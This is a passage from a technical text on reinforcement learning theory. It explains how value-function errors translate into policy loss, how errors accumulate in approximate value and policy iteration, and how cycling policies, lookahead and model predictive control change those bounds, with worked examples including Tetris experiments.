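Let ε₀ be the best achievable error, the smallest value error of any function with one value per group. It equals half the largest spread of V* within a group. An established result puts V̂ within 2ε₀/(1−γ) of V*, and Singh and Yee's theorem multiplies this by 2γ/(1−γ). Multiplying both sides by 1−γ then gives

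(1−γ) · (largest policy loss) ≤ (4γ/(1−γ)) · ε₀

Van Roy writes α for the discount factor and states the result for costs. The factor 1−γ on the left converts a loss of return into an average loss per step. At γ = 0.99 the coefficient on the right is 396. Van Roy proves that the bound is sharp when every state has equal weight, because some MDPs come arbitrarily close to it.

A group of 100 states illustrates what can go wrong. In one of them, x, the agent can stop for a reward of 0, which ends the task, or stay in x for a reward of −98. In each of the other 99 states, the only action gives a reward of 2 and leads to x. V* is 0 in x and 2 in the others, so a shared value of 1 would be within 1 of the truth everywhere, and ε₀ = 1. With equal weights and γ = 0.99, the shared value v must satisfy

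v = (99/100)(2 + 0.99v) + (1/100) max(−98 + 0.99v, 0)

The solution is v = 100. Staying in x then scores −98 + 99 = 1 and stopping scores 0, so the agent stays and loses 98 at every step. The formula treats arriving in x as arriving in a typical member of the group, so it counts the reward of 2 repeatedly, although the agent can collect it at most once.

An agent that starts in x never visits the other 99 states. If the average includes only x, the equation becomes v = max(−98 + 0.99v, 0), whose solution is 0, and the agent stops at once. The shared value is wrong by 2 in the other states, twice the smallest achievable error, but the agent loses no return.

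Van Roy's main theorem makes this improvement general. Let w be the greedy policy's long-run distribution, the share of time it spends in each state if it runs forever. If the averaging uses w as its weights, then

(1−γ) · E_w[V* − V^π̂] ≤ 2γε₀

At γ = 0.99 the coefficient is 1.98 instead of 396. A short argument explains why a whole factor of the horizon disappears.

1. Averaging within groups with weights w leaves the w-average of any function unchanged. V̂ comes from averaging TV̂ in this way, so V̂ and TV̂ have the same w-average.
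2. One step of the policy leaves w unchanged. The w-average of V̂ therefore equals the policy's average reward per step plus γ times itself, so it equals the average reward divided by 1−γ. This is also the w-average of V^π̂.
3. The average policy loss is therefore the w-average of V* − V̂. By step 1 and V* = TV*, this equals the w-average of TV* − TV̂, which is at most γ · 2ε₀/(1−γ).

The estimate equals the policy's actual return on average over the states the policy visits. An overestimate like the v = 100 above cannot persist, because the agent would visit that state and receive a lower return. The loss is then no larger than the value error, whereas the general theorem allows it to be 2γ/(1−γ) times as large.

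The comparison is meaningful only if ε₀ doesn't grow with the horizon as the values do, and Van Roy shows that it need not. The value of any policy is its average reward per step divided by 1−γ, plus a remainder that stays bounded as γ approaches 1. If the agent can get from any state to any other, the optimal average reward is the same from every starting state. The growing part of V* is then the same for every state, so grouped values can represent it exactly, and only the bounded remainder contributes to ε₀.

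As γ approaches 1, the bound on the loss per step therefore stays finite under the policy's own weights but grows without limit under equal weights. The actual loss per step is bounded within any one finite MDP, but Van Roy proves that for any number L, some MDP with equal weights has a limiting loss per step of at least L·ε₀. In the example, grouping n states can mask a penalty of up to 2(n−1) per step as γ approaches 1, while ε₀ stays at 1.

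Temporal-difference learning, or TD(0), applies these weights without computing them, because it updates each state as often as the agent visits it. After each step, it moves the value of the current state's group towards the one-step score. If the values converge, the result therefore satisfies the stronger bound.

The first of the theorem's three limits is that it bounds an average loss over the states where the greedy policy ends up, and this average can be small even when the loss from the starting state is large. Suppose the machine from the previous section, which a careless agent breaks with a 1 percent chance at each step, can be repaired, but repairs take 10,000 steps on average. In the long run a careless agent's machine is broken about 99 percent of the time, and while it is broken even the best policy has a value of only about 1. The average loss under w is therefore about 1,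 although an agent with a working machine loses about 50. This difference matters less as γ approaches 1, because the starting state then has less influence on the average reward.

A suitable V̂ may also not exist, because the weights depend on the policy, the policy depends on the values, and the values depend on the weights. Van Roy ensures that one exists by letting the agent sometimes take lower-scoring actions. This adds only a small, adjustable term to the bound, but whether TD(0) converges to this V̂ remained an open question.

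The result covers only grouped states. Van Roy notes that no comparable bounds are available for general linear formulas, even when states are weighted by the policy's own distribution.

### Estimates that are never too low

If V̂ is at least V* in every state, the agent never underrates the best action, and half of the error term disappears. What remains is the overrating of the chosen action, which is γ times the average of V̂ − V* over the next states. Those next states are themselves states that the agent visits. In symbols,

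γ Σ d(s) P(s′|s,π̂(s)) ≤ d(s′)

with the sum running over s, because d(s′) consists of these arrivals plus the share from starting in s′. The bound becomes

E_μ[V* − V^π̂] ≤ (1/(1−γ)) · E_d[V̂ − V*]

de Farias and Van Roy (2003), in *The Linear Programming Approach to Approximate Dynamic Programming*, proved this result for costs, where an optimistic estimate is one that is never too high. The factor of 2 is gone, and errors in unvisited states do not count at all, even if the best action leads there. The waiting agent nearly attains this bound. Its V̂ is 0.0101 too high in the one state it visits, which allows a loss of 1.01 at γ = 0.99, and it loses 1.

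Their method finds such an estimate with a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. In terms of rewards, it minimises the weighted sum Σ c(s)V(s) over functions V that satisfy V(s) ≥ (TV)(s) in every state. Applying T repeatedly to such a function never raises it and leads to V*, so it cannot lie below V* anywhere. The agent can check these constraints without knowing V*.

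If the value function has a separate entry for every state, the program returns V* for any positive weights c(s). If the value function is limited to a formula that can't represent every function, the program returns the allowed function with the smallest c-weighted average distance from V*, so the weights determine where the approximation is good. The loss bound suggests setting c equal to d, but d depends on the program's solution. De Farias and Van Roy propose solving the program several times and updating the weights after each solution. In some problems, a designer can guess suitable weights. In a network of queues, for instance, sensible policies keep the queues short, so states with very long queues need little weight.

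The program has one constraint for every state and action, so in practice de Farias and Van Roy use only a sample of them. Keeping the estimates optimistic may also worsen the fit, since the formula must stay on one side of V*. Desai, Farias and Moallemi (2012), in *Approximate Dynamic Programming*, ask whether relaxing this requirement could give better approximations and better policies. A later section covers methods that deliberately make the estimates too low.

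### Bounds for fitted algorithms

Munos extended guarantees for approximate dynamic programming from the largest error to weighted average errors, for policy iteration in 2003 and for value iteration in 2007. In Scherrer's summary of this work, the bounds multiply the error on the data by C if it is an average absolute error and by √C if it is a root-mean-square error. The bounds also contain an additional factor of the horizon, which comes from repeated re-estimation and is discussed in the next section.

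The coefficient in these results is stricter than the one above, because the proof has to follow the agent through the policies of many rounds. For each number of steps i, let c(i) be the smallest constant such that no sequence of i policies can make any state more than c(i) times as likely after i steps as it is in the data. C is then the weighted average

C = (1−γ)² Σ (i+1) γⁱ c(i)

over i = 0, 1, 2, …. Farahmand and colleagues (2010), among others, worked on improving these constants, but Scherrer notes that they can still be infinite, for example when the transitions are deterministic. He considers a state with infinitely many actions, each of which leads to a different next state. No data distribution can give all of those states a positive minimum weight, so c(1) is infinite. With N actions instead, c(1) is at least N.

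Another coefficient covers only the states that the optimal policy visits. In the same example, it would be 1 if the data came from that policy. Scherrer shows that this coefficient is never worse than an averaged version of the coefficient for all sequences of policies, and can be far better. He calls it a mild condition that the coefficient be finite, because an expert in the field can often say roughly where a good policy goes. This condition is enough to bound the loss for some algorithms that change the policy more cautiously, which a later section describes.

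Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, review a recent bound for fitted Q-iteration with neural networks that still requires finite coverage of every sequence of policies. The bound's coefficient averages the ratio of how often a policy visits a state to how often that state appears in the data, instead of taking the largest ratio. Suppose a policy spends 1 percent of its time in a state that makes up 0.001 percent of the data and matches the data closely elsewhere. The largest ratio is 1,000, and its square root is about 32. The root-mean-square ratio, averaged over the data, is only √(0.01²/0.00001 + 0.98), or about 3.3. Averaging therefore makes the bound much less sensitive to a poorly covered state that the policy rarely visits.

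Some analyses assume both coverage and completeness, the closure under the Bellman operator that Hu and colleagues also assumed. *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2026) lists Chen and Jiang (2019) among them. Without a condition like completeness, errors can grow from round to round even if the candidates include the correct function.

The Bellman residual gives a weighted bound with only one factor of the horizon. For a fixed policy, as Fujimoto and colleagues showed, the value error is 1/(1−γ) times the average residual along the policy's path. Apply this to the greedy policy and to the optimal policy, and compare the two at the start. Because Q̂ scores the greedy action at least as high as the optimal one,

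E_μ[V* − V^π̂] ≤ (1/(1−γ)) · { E_d*[TQ̂ − Q̂] + E_d[Q̂ − TQ̂] }

where d* and d are the shares of discounted time that the optimal and greedy policies spend on each state-action pair, and TQ̂ is the one-step target for Q̂. A value below its target does harm only on the optimal policy's path, and a value above its target does harm only on the greedy policy's path. Xie and Jiang (2020) use this inequality in *Q\* Approximation Schemes for Batch Reinforcement Learning*. If the data cover both paths with coefficient C, the loss is at most 2√C/(1−γ) times the root-mean-square residual.

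The Bellman residual is difficult to measure when transitions are random and the agent does not know their probabilities. The target computed from a single recorded transition depends on which next state happened to occur, so squaring the difference between the target and the predicted value adds the target's variance to the estimate. Algorithms that minimise the residual therefore need a correction, which requires further assumptions.

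### An experiment that varies the coverage

Geist and colleagues tested how strongly the coefficient affects learning. They generated 100 random MDPs with 30 states, four actions and two possible next states per action. Rewards were zero except in a tenth of the states, and γ was 0.99. They then trained policies with two methods that adjust the policy directly. The first raises the policy's average return over a sampling distribution ν. The second reduces the policy's average residual, E_ν[TV^π − V^π], the amount by which one greedy step would improve on the policy.

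The performance difference identity links this residual to the loss. With the optimal policy's visits d* as weights, now counted by state, it gives

E_μ[V* − V^π] ≤ (1/(1−γ)) · E_d*[TV^π − V^π] ≤ (C/(1−γ)) · E_ν[TV^π − V^π]

Here C compares the optimal policy's visits with ν. Geist and colleagues measured performance from a single starting state and mixed that state with the optimal policy's visits to form ν. A share 1/k of the mixture came from those visits, which made C equal to k, and they varied k from 1 to 25.

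At C = 1, the residual method performed as well as the direct method, which raises the average return directly. As C grew, the residual method's error rose steeply until the method no longer improved on the initial policy, even though it always reached a lower residual than the direct method. The direct method worked equally well for every value of C. It also did better in a separate test with uniform sampling, where its error sometimes fell while its residual rose.

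The experiment confirms that a policy can be poor despite a small average residual if the average gives too much weight to the wrong states. It is also a reason for caution in interpreting C, because the only known guarantee for the direct method also contains C, yet that method's results did not depend on it. Both methods used exact gradients, which are unavailable in large problems. The residual was also computed from the policy's true value, so the test did not include the approximation errors of a learned V̂.

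### When C is unknown or infinite

The C in all these bounds depends on the policy that learning will produce, so nobody knows it in advance, and the versions of C that cover every possible policy may be infinite. A designer therefore cannot use these bounds to certify a policy before running it.

However, an infinite coefficient often reflects a real lack of information. Suppose an agent makes 20 choices between two actions, leading to about a million different endings, only one of which gives a reward. Whatever the data distribution, at least one ending has a probability of no more than one in a million. If that ending holds the reward, a data set of a few thousand runs will almost certainly miss it, and no method can find it except by luck. *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Jiang, 2019) uses trees of this kind to prove that learning from recorded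 data can require impractically many samples if nothing limits the mismatch, even when the candidate functions are ideal.

More data from the same source may not help either. Kakade and Langford describe a corridor of n states where two of the three actions move the agent away from the goal. From the far end, an agent acting at random takes an average of 3(2ⁿ − n − 1) steps to reach the goal, or about 10¹⁵ steps for n = 50. Data recorded from this agent would therefore almost never include the states near the goal, which an optimal policy reaches quickly.

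Their remedy is a restart distribution, which lets the agent begin from states chosen by a designer. In a simulator, the designer can spread these states widely. If the data cover N states equally, C is at most N for any policy, and smaller if the policy spreads its visits. This guarantee is meaningful for a few hundred states, but at a million states even √C can be as large as 1,000.

After learning, the greedy policy is fixed, so its coverage can be estimated. For each state-action pair, van der Laan and Kallus estimate the ratio of how often a given policy visits the pair to how often it appears in the data. The visits follow a recursion in which the time spent on a pair equals 1−γ times its share of the starting distribution, plus γ times the time spent on the pairs that lead to it. Their method repeatedly fits a function to this recursion using recorded transitions. The candidate functions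 must include the true ratio or come close to it, but the method does not need completeness.

If the policy reaches state-action pairs that the data do not cover, the full ratio is undefined. The method then counts only the discounted time before the first such pair. When rewards are never negative, the reward collected up to that point gives a lower bound on the policy's value. The share of discounted time counted also indicates how much the bound may leave out. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and the method counts 90 percent of the discounted time, the remaining 10 percent can add at most 0.1/0.01 = 10 to the return.

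These calculations use estimated ratios, and they evaluate the greedy policy without comparing its return with V*. For example, a designer can learn that a policy earns at least 60, but not whether a better policy would earn 65 or 95.

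## What happens when each value estimate is built on the last?

Algorithms usually learn a value function over many rounds, using each estimate to calculate the targets for the next. Each round adds a new error to those carried over from earlier rounds. Even if no round adds an error larger than η, the final values can be wrong by much more than η, and the greedy policy's loss of return can be far larger still.

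### Approximate value iteration and approximate policy iteration

Exact value iteration applies the Bellman operator T once per round. Approximate value iteration does the same with an error:

V_k = TV_{k−1} + e_k

where e_k is at most η in size in every state. The error may arise because the agent's formula cannot represent TV_{k−1}, or because the agent estimates it from a limited number of samples. Fitted Q-iteration is the version for action values.

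Policy iteration keeps a policy as well as a value function. In round k it computes the value function V^{π_k} of the current policy π_k, then switches to a policy that is greedy for those values. Without errors, the new policy is never worse than the old one, and in a finite MDP the algorithm reaches an optimal policy after finitely many rounds. Approximate policy iteration instead computes V_k = V^{π_k} + e_k, where e_k is a small evaluation error, and chooses π_{k+1} to be greedy for V_k.

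Scherrer and Lesner (2012), in *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, start from a well-known bound that covers both algorithms. As the number of rounds grows, the largest policy loss is at most

2γη/(1−γ)²

For value iteration, the proof takes two steps.

**Step 1.** Errors accumulate in the values. Because V* = TV* and T shrinks distances by the factor γ,

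‖V* − V_k‖∞ ≤ γ‖V* − V_{k−1}‖∞ + η

Each round multiplies the previous round's error by at most the discount factor γ and adds at most η of new error. Over many rounds, the effect of the starting values fades, leaving an error of at most η(1 + γ + γ² + …) = η/(1−γ).

**Step 2.** The greedy policy amplifies the accumulated error. Setting ε = η/(1−γ) in Singh and Yee's bound, 2γε/(1−γ), gives the result.

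At γ = 0.99, accumulation multiplies η by 100 and the greedy step multiplies the result by 198, for a total factor of 19,800. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, returns lie between 0 and 100, so the bound is below the largest possible loss only when η is below about 0.005, which is 0.005 percent of the range of returns.

Policy iteration reaches the same constant by another route. The greedy policy π_{k+1} picks actions whose one-step scores under V^{π_k} are at most 2γη below those of π_k's own actions. Repeated over the effective horizon, this can make π_{k+1} worse than π_k by up to 2γη/(1−γ). If L_k is the largest loss of π_k, then

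L_{k+1} ≤ γL_k + 2γη + γ · 2γη/(1−γ) = γL_k + 2γη/(1−γ)

In the middle expression, γL_k is the old loss after one step of lookahead, 2γη is the loss from a wrong choice now, and the last term covers the possible decline from π_k to π_{k+1} at all later steps. Over many rounds, the total gains another factor of 1/(1−γ).

### A chain on which the errors travel

The constant 2γ/(1−γ)² cannot be lowered without an assumption about the MDP or the errors. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis showed this for policy iteration in their 1996 book *Neuro-Dynamic Programming*, and Scherrer and Lesner later used the same example to show it for value iteration. Many researchers regarded the constant as too pessimistic for practical use.

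The example is a chain of states numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. State 1 is absorbing and gives no reward. In every other state i the agent can move to state i−1 for a reward of 0, or stay for a penalty of

2η(γ + γ² + … + γ^(i−1))

Moving is always optimal, so V* is 0 everywhere. With γ = 0.9 and η = 1, the penalties are 1.8 in state 2, 3.42 in state 3 and 4.88 in state 4, and they approach 18 further along the chain.

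Value iteration starts from the exact values, V₀ = 0. In round k, the error is −1 in state k, +1 in state k+1, and 0 in every other state.

In round 1, applying T leaves all values at 0, and the errors then change them to −1 in state 1 and +1 in state 2. In state 2, moving scores 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9, and staying scores −1.8 + 0.9 × 1 = −0.9. The actions tie, so a greedy policy may stay forever and lose 1.8/0.1 = 18.

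In round 2, T copies each value one state up the chain, discounted by 0.9. State 2 gets −0.9 from state 1, and state 3 gets +0.9 from state 2. New errors in these two states push their values further apart, to −1.9 and +1.9. In state 2 the agent now moves, because moving scores −0.81 and staying scores −3.51. But in state 3 both actions now score −1.71, so the agent may stay there and lose 3.42 per step.

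| Round | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 | Where the greedy policy may stay | Loss there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | state 2 | 18.0 |
| 2 | −0.9 | −1.9 | 1.9 | 0 | 0 | state 3 | 34.2 |
| 3 | −0.81 | −0.81 | −2.71 | 2.71 | 0 | state 4 | 48.8 |

The largest value error grows from 1 to 1.9 to 2.71 over the first three rounds and approaches 10. The loss in each round is exactly 18 times that error, so it approaches 180, and it passes 90 percent of that limit in round 22. In every round the greedy policy is wrong in only one state, a different one each time.

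Policy iteration fails on the same chain with the same errors. The first mistake again makes the policy stay in state 2, whose true value under that policy is −18. State 3 then has a true value of −16.2, because the policy moves from there to state 2. With errors of −1 in state 2 and +1 in state 3, moving from state 3 scores 0.9 × (−19) = −17.1 and staying scores −3.42 + 0.9 × (−15.2), which is also −17.1. The new policy corrects the mistake in state 2, but because of this tie it may now stay in state 3, even though moving to state 2 would no longer leave it stuck there.

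In Scherrer's simpler version, the chain is finite and the agent has a choice only in the last state. Each round underestimates a single state, one step further along than in the round before. With γ = 0.9, errors of size 1 and 12 states, the underestimate of the state next to the last one has grown to 6.5 by the time it affects the choice. This can lead the agent to accept a penalty of 5.9 per step, for a loss of 59.

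Both versions require the errors to occur in the right place with the right sign in every round. If the errors were independent, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, their discounted sum along a single path would have a standard deviation of at most σ/√(1−γ²). At γ = 0.99 that is about 7σ, whereas errors that all have the same sign can add up to 100η. In practice, errors often do have the same sign, because the same formula supplies the values in every round and taking the maximum tends to overestimate the value of the chosen action.

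### Cycling through old policies

The agent can remove a whole factor of the horizon without making its estimates any more accurate. Instead of repeating the latest greedy policy forever, it uses that policy for one step, the previous round's policy for the next step, and so on back through the last m policies. Then it starts again with the latest. Scherrer and Lesner prove that, after many rounds of value iteration, the loss of this cycle is at most

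2γη/((1−γ)(1−γ^m))

which is the original bound divided by (1−γ^m)/(1−γ). As m grows, it approaches 2γη/(1−γ).

It is surprising at first that cycling through the most recent greedy policies helps, because every MDP has an optimal policy that doesn't depend on time. Let π_k be the greedy policy for V_{k−1}. Apart from the error in round k, V_k is the value of following π_k for one step and then receiving V_{k−1}. V_{k−1} was built the same way from π_{k−1} and V_{k−2}. So V_k estimates the return from using π_k, then π_{k−1}, then π_{k−2}, which is what the cycle does. It may be a poor estimate of the return from using π_k at every step.

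For a long cycle, the bound follows almost directly. The target TV_{k−1} differs from the cycle's true value by at most about γη/(1−γ), because the errors from earlier rounds are discounted by γ, γ², and so on. The target is also within γη/(1−γ) of V*, by step 1 above and one more application of T. The loss is at most the sum of these two distances.

On the chain, cycling through two policies is enough to keep the agent from getting stuck. After round 3, the latest policy keeps the agent in state 4, and the previous one keeps it in state 3. An agent in state 4 first follows the latest policy and incurs the penalty of 4.88 once. The older policy then moves it to state 3, and the latest policy moves it on to state 2, so the loss is 4.88 instead of 48.8.

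An MDP designed to exploit the cycle can cause a larger loss. Lesner and Scherrer (2013), in *Tight Performance Bounds for Approximate Modified Policy Iteration with Non-Stationary Policies*, changed the chain so that the wrong action moves the agent m−1 states up instead of leaving it in place. The other policies in the cycle then bring it back down by the time the latest policy acts again and repeats its mistake. The agent incurs the penalty once every m steps, and its loss exactly equals the bound for cycles. With m = 2 and γ = 0.9, the limit is 95 instead of 180.

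At γ = 0.99 the guarantee improves quickly with the first hundred policies and hardly at all after a few hundred.

| Policies in the cycle, m | Limit on the loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 19,800η |
| 10 | 2,071η |
| 100 | 312η |
| 500 | 199η |
| no limit | 198η |

A period m equal to the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is nearly enough. Scherrer and Lesner show that γ^m is then at most 1/e, so the bound is at most 3.164γη/(1−γ).

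A more familiar scheme, in which the agent ignores all rewards after some step T, also shows why time-dependent policies help. The shortened task can be solved with a separate policy for each number of remaining steps, and errors of η per round then reduce the return on that task by at most 2η(1−γ^T)/(1−γ). Lesner and Scherrer point out that this scheme also avoids the squared horizon, but T must be large enough for the ignored rewards not to matter. If η is 1 percent of the largest reward and γ = 0.99, keeping the loss from ignored rewards below η/(1−γ) takes 459 policies. The total loss is then at most about 300η, close to the bound for a cycle of 100 policies.

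The main drawback is memory, since the agent has to store m policies, or the m value functions that define them. This is the only drawback for value iteration, because its rounds do not change. Policy iteration also has to evaluate the whole cycle in every round instead of just the latest policy. Scherrer (2014), in *Approximate Policy Iteration Schemes*, treats the cycle length as a way to trade memory for performance. Ordinary policy iteration stores one policy. A variant that keeps every policy since the start has much better guarantees, but its memory use grows with the number of rounds, which becomes a problem when γ is close to 1.

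A single policy can also avoid the squared horizon. *Confident Approximate Policy Iteration for Efficient Local Planning in q^π-realizable MDPs* (Weisz, György and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm that changes the action in a state only when the estimates guarantee that the new action is better. If the estimated action values of the current policy are within η of the truth, the new action must score more than 2η above the old one. The policy therefore never gets worse between rounds, and the term for that decline drops out of the inequality for L_{k+1}. An action that the agent keeps may score up to 2η below the best-scoring one, so its true value may be up to 4η lower. This gives L_{k+1} ≤ γL_k + 4η, and the bound on the loss approaches 4η/(1−γ), or 400η at γ = 0.99.

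On the chain, this rule would never leave the optimal policy, because it doesn't switch when actions tie. But the agent needs to know η, and its action in a state may date from any earlier round, so memory again grows with the effective horizon. Weisz and colleagues preferred a single policy because their planner relies on a formula that fits the values of ordinary policies well. The values of a cycle could be much harder to fit, which would raise η.

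### When the estimates settle down

The squared horizon also disappears if the values V_k converge to some fixed V̂. The error in each round then approaches V̂ − TV̂, so the Bellman residual δ of V̂ is at most η. The earlier residual bound, 2γδ/(1−γ), limits the loss to 2γη/(1−γ), or 198η at γ = 0.99. On the chain, the values never converge because the errors move to new states in every round.

Approximate value iteration is not guaranteed to converge in general. It does converge for grouped states with fixed weights, but even then η may be large. In the earlier example of 100 grouped states, η settles at 99, although the best achievable error ε₀ is only 1. Even a formula that can represent V* closely may give a large η, because it has to fit the targets computed at each iteration.

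Sometimes only the policy settles while the values keep fluctuating. How much this helps depends on the algorithm, as Scherrer shows for λ policy iteration, a family introduced by Bertsekas and Ioffe in 1996. After choosing a greedy policy, value iteration moves its estimate one step towards that policy's true value, while policy iteration goes all the way. A parameter λ between 0 and 1 sets how far λ policy iteration goes, with value iteration at λ = 0 and policy iteration at λ = 1. Once the policy has settled, the loss is at most

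2γ(1−λγ)η/(1−γ)²

At γ = 0.99, the bound on the loss is 19,800η for value iteration (λ = 0), about 2,160η for λ = 0.9 and 198η for policy iteration (λ = 1). Value iteration carries old errors forward even when the policy no longer changes. Policy iteration computes the policy's value from scratch in each round, so only the latest error affects the result.

### Experiments with Tetris

Bertsekas and Ioffe had tested λ policy iteration on the video game Tetris. The scores rose within a few rounds, then gradually fell by a large amount. They called this "paradoxical" and could not explain it. Errors that build on each other might cause such a decline, so Scherrer repeated the experiment.

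In Tetris, the player drops pieces of seven shapes onto a board 10 columns wide and 20 rows high, and each completed line disappears and earns a reward of 1. There is no discounting, but every game eventually ends, because some sequences of pieces end it however the player places them. Scherrer adapted the bounds to this setting. If any n moves end the game with probability at least 1−α, then n/(1−α) replaces the effective horizon, and the bound again contains the square of this quantity.

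The value function was a weighted sum of 21 features of the wall of pieces, such as the height of each column and the number of holes. The program played 100 games per round to update the weights, and Scherrer averaged ten runs for each setting of λ.

The first policy cleared about 30 lines per game. Scores then dropped to almost zero because the initial values were negative everywhere, which true values cannot be. They began to recover after about ten rounds. For a wide range of λ, scores levelled off at around 4,000 lines per game and did not collapse later. Larger values of λ generally led to faster learning, and 0.9 seemed to work best. At λ = 1 the scores never rose, probably because estimates based on the outcomes of whole games were too noisy. The bound for a settled policy is lowest at λ = 1 if η is fixed, but here η increased with λ.

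Scherrer reproduced the earlier decline by changing one detail. His original program set the value of a finished game to zero, its exact value. When he used the formula's estimate for the final wall instead, the scores rose and fell much as in 1996, and the weights diverged. The altered program used its old estimate for the final wall as the new target, so errors there were never corrected, and without discounting they passed to earlier positions at full strength. In the published version of his paper, Scherrer attributes the puzzling results to a minor implementation error and suggests that the method may be more stable than people had thought.

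These experiments show that repeated estimation with a crude formula can improve a policy more than a hundredfold. They do not test the bound, because nobody knows V* for Tetris and the errors in each round were not small by any known measure. The approach can get past the plateau at 4,000 lines. Scherrer et al. (2015), in *Approximate Modified Policy Iteration and Its Application to the Game of Tetris*, report that a related method, which trains a classifier to choose actions as well as estimating a value function, beat the existing dynamic programming methods by a large margin.

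## Can the same value function be used more safely?

The greedy policy is only one way to act on V̂. An agent can also compare longer plans, randomise between actions with similar scores, move gradually away from a policy that already works, or lower some of the values before acting on them. The table lists the methods whose guarantees refer to V*, with the largest possible loss at γ = 0.99.

| Way of acting | Largest loss | At γ = 0.99 | Main price |
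|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, one step ahead | 2γε/(1−γ) | 198ε | – |
| Ten steps ahead, with a new plan at every step | 2γ^h ε/(1−γ), h = 10 | 181ε | an accurate model and much more computation |
| Ten steps ahead, carrying out each plan in full | 2γ^h ε/(1−γ^h), h = 10 | 19ε | the same, and slower reactions if the model is wrong |
| Random choice among near-ties in Q̂ | 4ε/(1−γ) | 400ε | occasional bad actions, and ε must be known |
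| Greedy on values that never exceed their own one-step update | ε | ε | values that may be very low |

### Looking several steps ahead

An agent with an exact model can compare plans of h steps. It adds up the discounted rewards along each plan, adds γ^h times V̂ of the state where the plan ends, and picks the plan with the highest total. If transitions are random, a plan is a rule for choosing the action at each step, so later actions can depend on the state the agent reaches.

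Suppose the agent takes only the first action and then makes a new plan. Efroni, Dalal and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond the One-Step Greedy Approach in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this is the same as acting greedily on T^(h−1)V̂, because the best total over the last h−1 steps of a plan is what h−1 applications of T compute. Each application shrinks the error to at most γ times its size, so T^(h−1)V̂ is within γ^(h−1)ε of V*. Singh and Yee's bound then gives

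2γ · γ^(h−1)ε/(1−γ) = 2γ^h ε/(1−γ)

At γ = 0.99, looking ten steps ahead lowers the bound by only 9 percent, from 198ε to 181ε. Reducing it to a tenth requires looking about 230 steps ahead.

The actual loss can fall much faster than the bound. In the three-state example, where errors of 0.05 kept the greedy agent in A, looking two steps ahead is enough to make it move, because staying then scores 10.69 and moving scores 10.76. *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that in any finite problem with discounting, a long enough lookahead gives an optimal policy however large the error is. This is because the agent cannot choose a wrong action once 2γ^h ε is below the smallest action gap. If V̂ is zero everywhere in the three-state example, ε is 12 and this condition requires 55 steps, but nine are enough because the greedy policy was already optimal after eight rounds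 of value iteration from zero.

Now suppose the agent carries out all h steps before planning again. Let L be its largest loss from any state. Its plan scores at least as high under V̂ as h steps of optimal behaviour. The scores differ from the true values only through the final state, where an error of up to ε is discounted by γ^h. If the agent acted optimally after the plan, it would therefore lose at most 2γ^h ε. Instead it starts another plan, so

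L ≤ 2γ^h ε + γ^h L

and L is at most 2γ^h ε/(1−γ^h), or 19ε for ten steps.

Surprisingly, giving up the chance to replan improves the guarantee almost tenfold. An example with γ = 0.99, h = 10 and ε = 1 shows how this can happen. In state A, the agent can stay with a penalty of 1.81 or move without penalty into a corridor of ten states. It passes through the corridor automatically, receives no reward there and remains in the tenth state. V̂ is exact except that it is 1 too high in the ninth corridor state and 1 too low in the tenth.

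Moving at once brings the agent to the tenth state after ten steps, for a score of −0.90. Staying once and then moving brings it to the ninth, for a score of −1.81 + 0.90, which is the same before rounding. The agent may therefore stay, planning to leave on the next step. If it replans, it faces the same comparison again and may never leave, for a loss of 181, whereas if it follows its plan, it leaves after one step and loses 1.81. As with the cycling policies of the previous section, the agent avoids repeating one mistake because its behaviour changes over time.

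The example shows that the second guarantee, obtained by replacing γ with γ^h throughout the one-step bound, is wrong for an agent that replans. Efroni and colleagues similarly warn that some results for policy iteration carry over to h steps only if part of the formula stays unchanged.

The main drawback of lookahead is the computation it requires. With four actions and deterministic transitions, there are about a million sequences of ten actions. *Policy Mirror Descent with Lookahead* (2024) finds the same trade-off during learning, where deeper lookahead needs fewer samples but more computation. AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, expands only part of the tree of possible moves. Rawat describes its search as shrinking the error of the network's values by a factor of γ per level, but the bounds above assume a complete search.

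The gain is easier to see in tasks with a fixed number of steps, H. *Online Planning with Lookahead Policies* (2019) studies an algorithm that re-estimates values only once every h steps, with a fresh error of at most η each time. The loss is at most 2Hη/h. For a task of 100 steps, the bound is 20η with h = 10 instead of 200η with h = 1.

### Planning with a wrong model

Robotics engineers use the term model predictive control for planning a fixed number of steps, taking the first action and planning again. The models used for planning are often crude. *Blending MPC & Value Function Approximation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Bhardwaj, Choudhury and Boots, 2020) gives a bound that includes the model's errors. Let α be an upper limit on both the error in any predicted cost and the total absolute error in the next-state probabilities. If costs lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the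 bound works out as follows.

| Steps in the plan | Multiple of ε | Multiple of α | Bound for ε = 1, α = 0.001 | Bound for ε = 0.1, α = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 198 | 10,100 | 208 | 29.9 |
| 10 | 18.9 | 10,554 | 29.5 | 12.4 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 15,816 | 17.0 | 15.9 |

The longest plan has the best guarantee with the poorer value function, but with the better one, a ten-step plan has a better guarantee than a hundred-step plan. This difference comes partly from the proof, which multiplies the model error by the length of the plan. If we instead count each step's model error once, by its effect on all later costs, the coefficient of α is 10,100 for every plan length.

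Model error can undo the gain from planning. An agent that acts greedily on Q̂ uses no model, and its loss is at most 200ε. Ten-step planning has a weaker guarantee once the model error α exceeds about 0.017ε. When ε = 1, a model reaches that threshold if it assigns just under 1 percent of the probability to the wrong next states.

The proof also assumes that the agent carries out each plan in full, but the algorithm in the same paper replans after every action. The corridor example shows that the bound can fail for an agent that replans, even with a perfect model. The same caution applies to *TD-M(PC)$^2$* (2025), which restates a bound of this type and adds a term for imperfect planning. If each plan falls short of the best one by up to κ, the loss grows by κ/(1−γ^h), or about 10.5κ for ten steps. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) uses the same three kinds of error to argue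 that lookahead is more robust than one-step greedy choice to some approximation errors.

Bhardwaj and colleagues propose to use Q̂ at every step of the plan instead of only at the end. At each step, their score is a weighted average:

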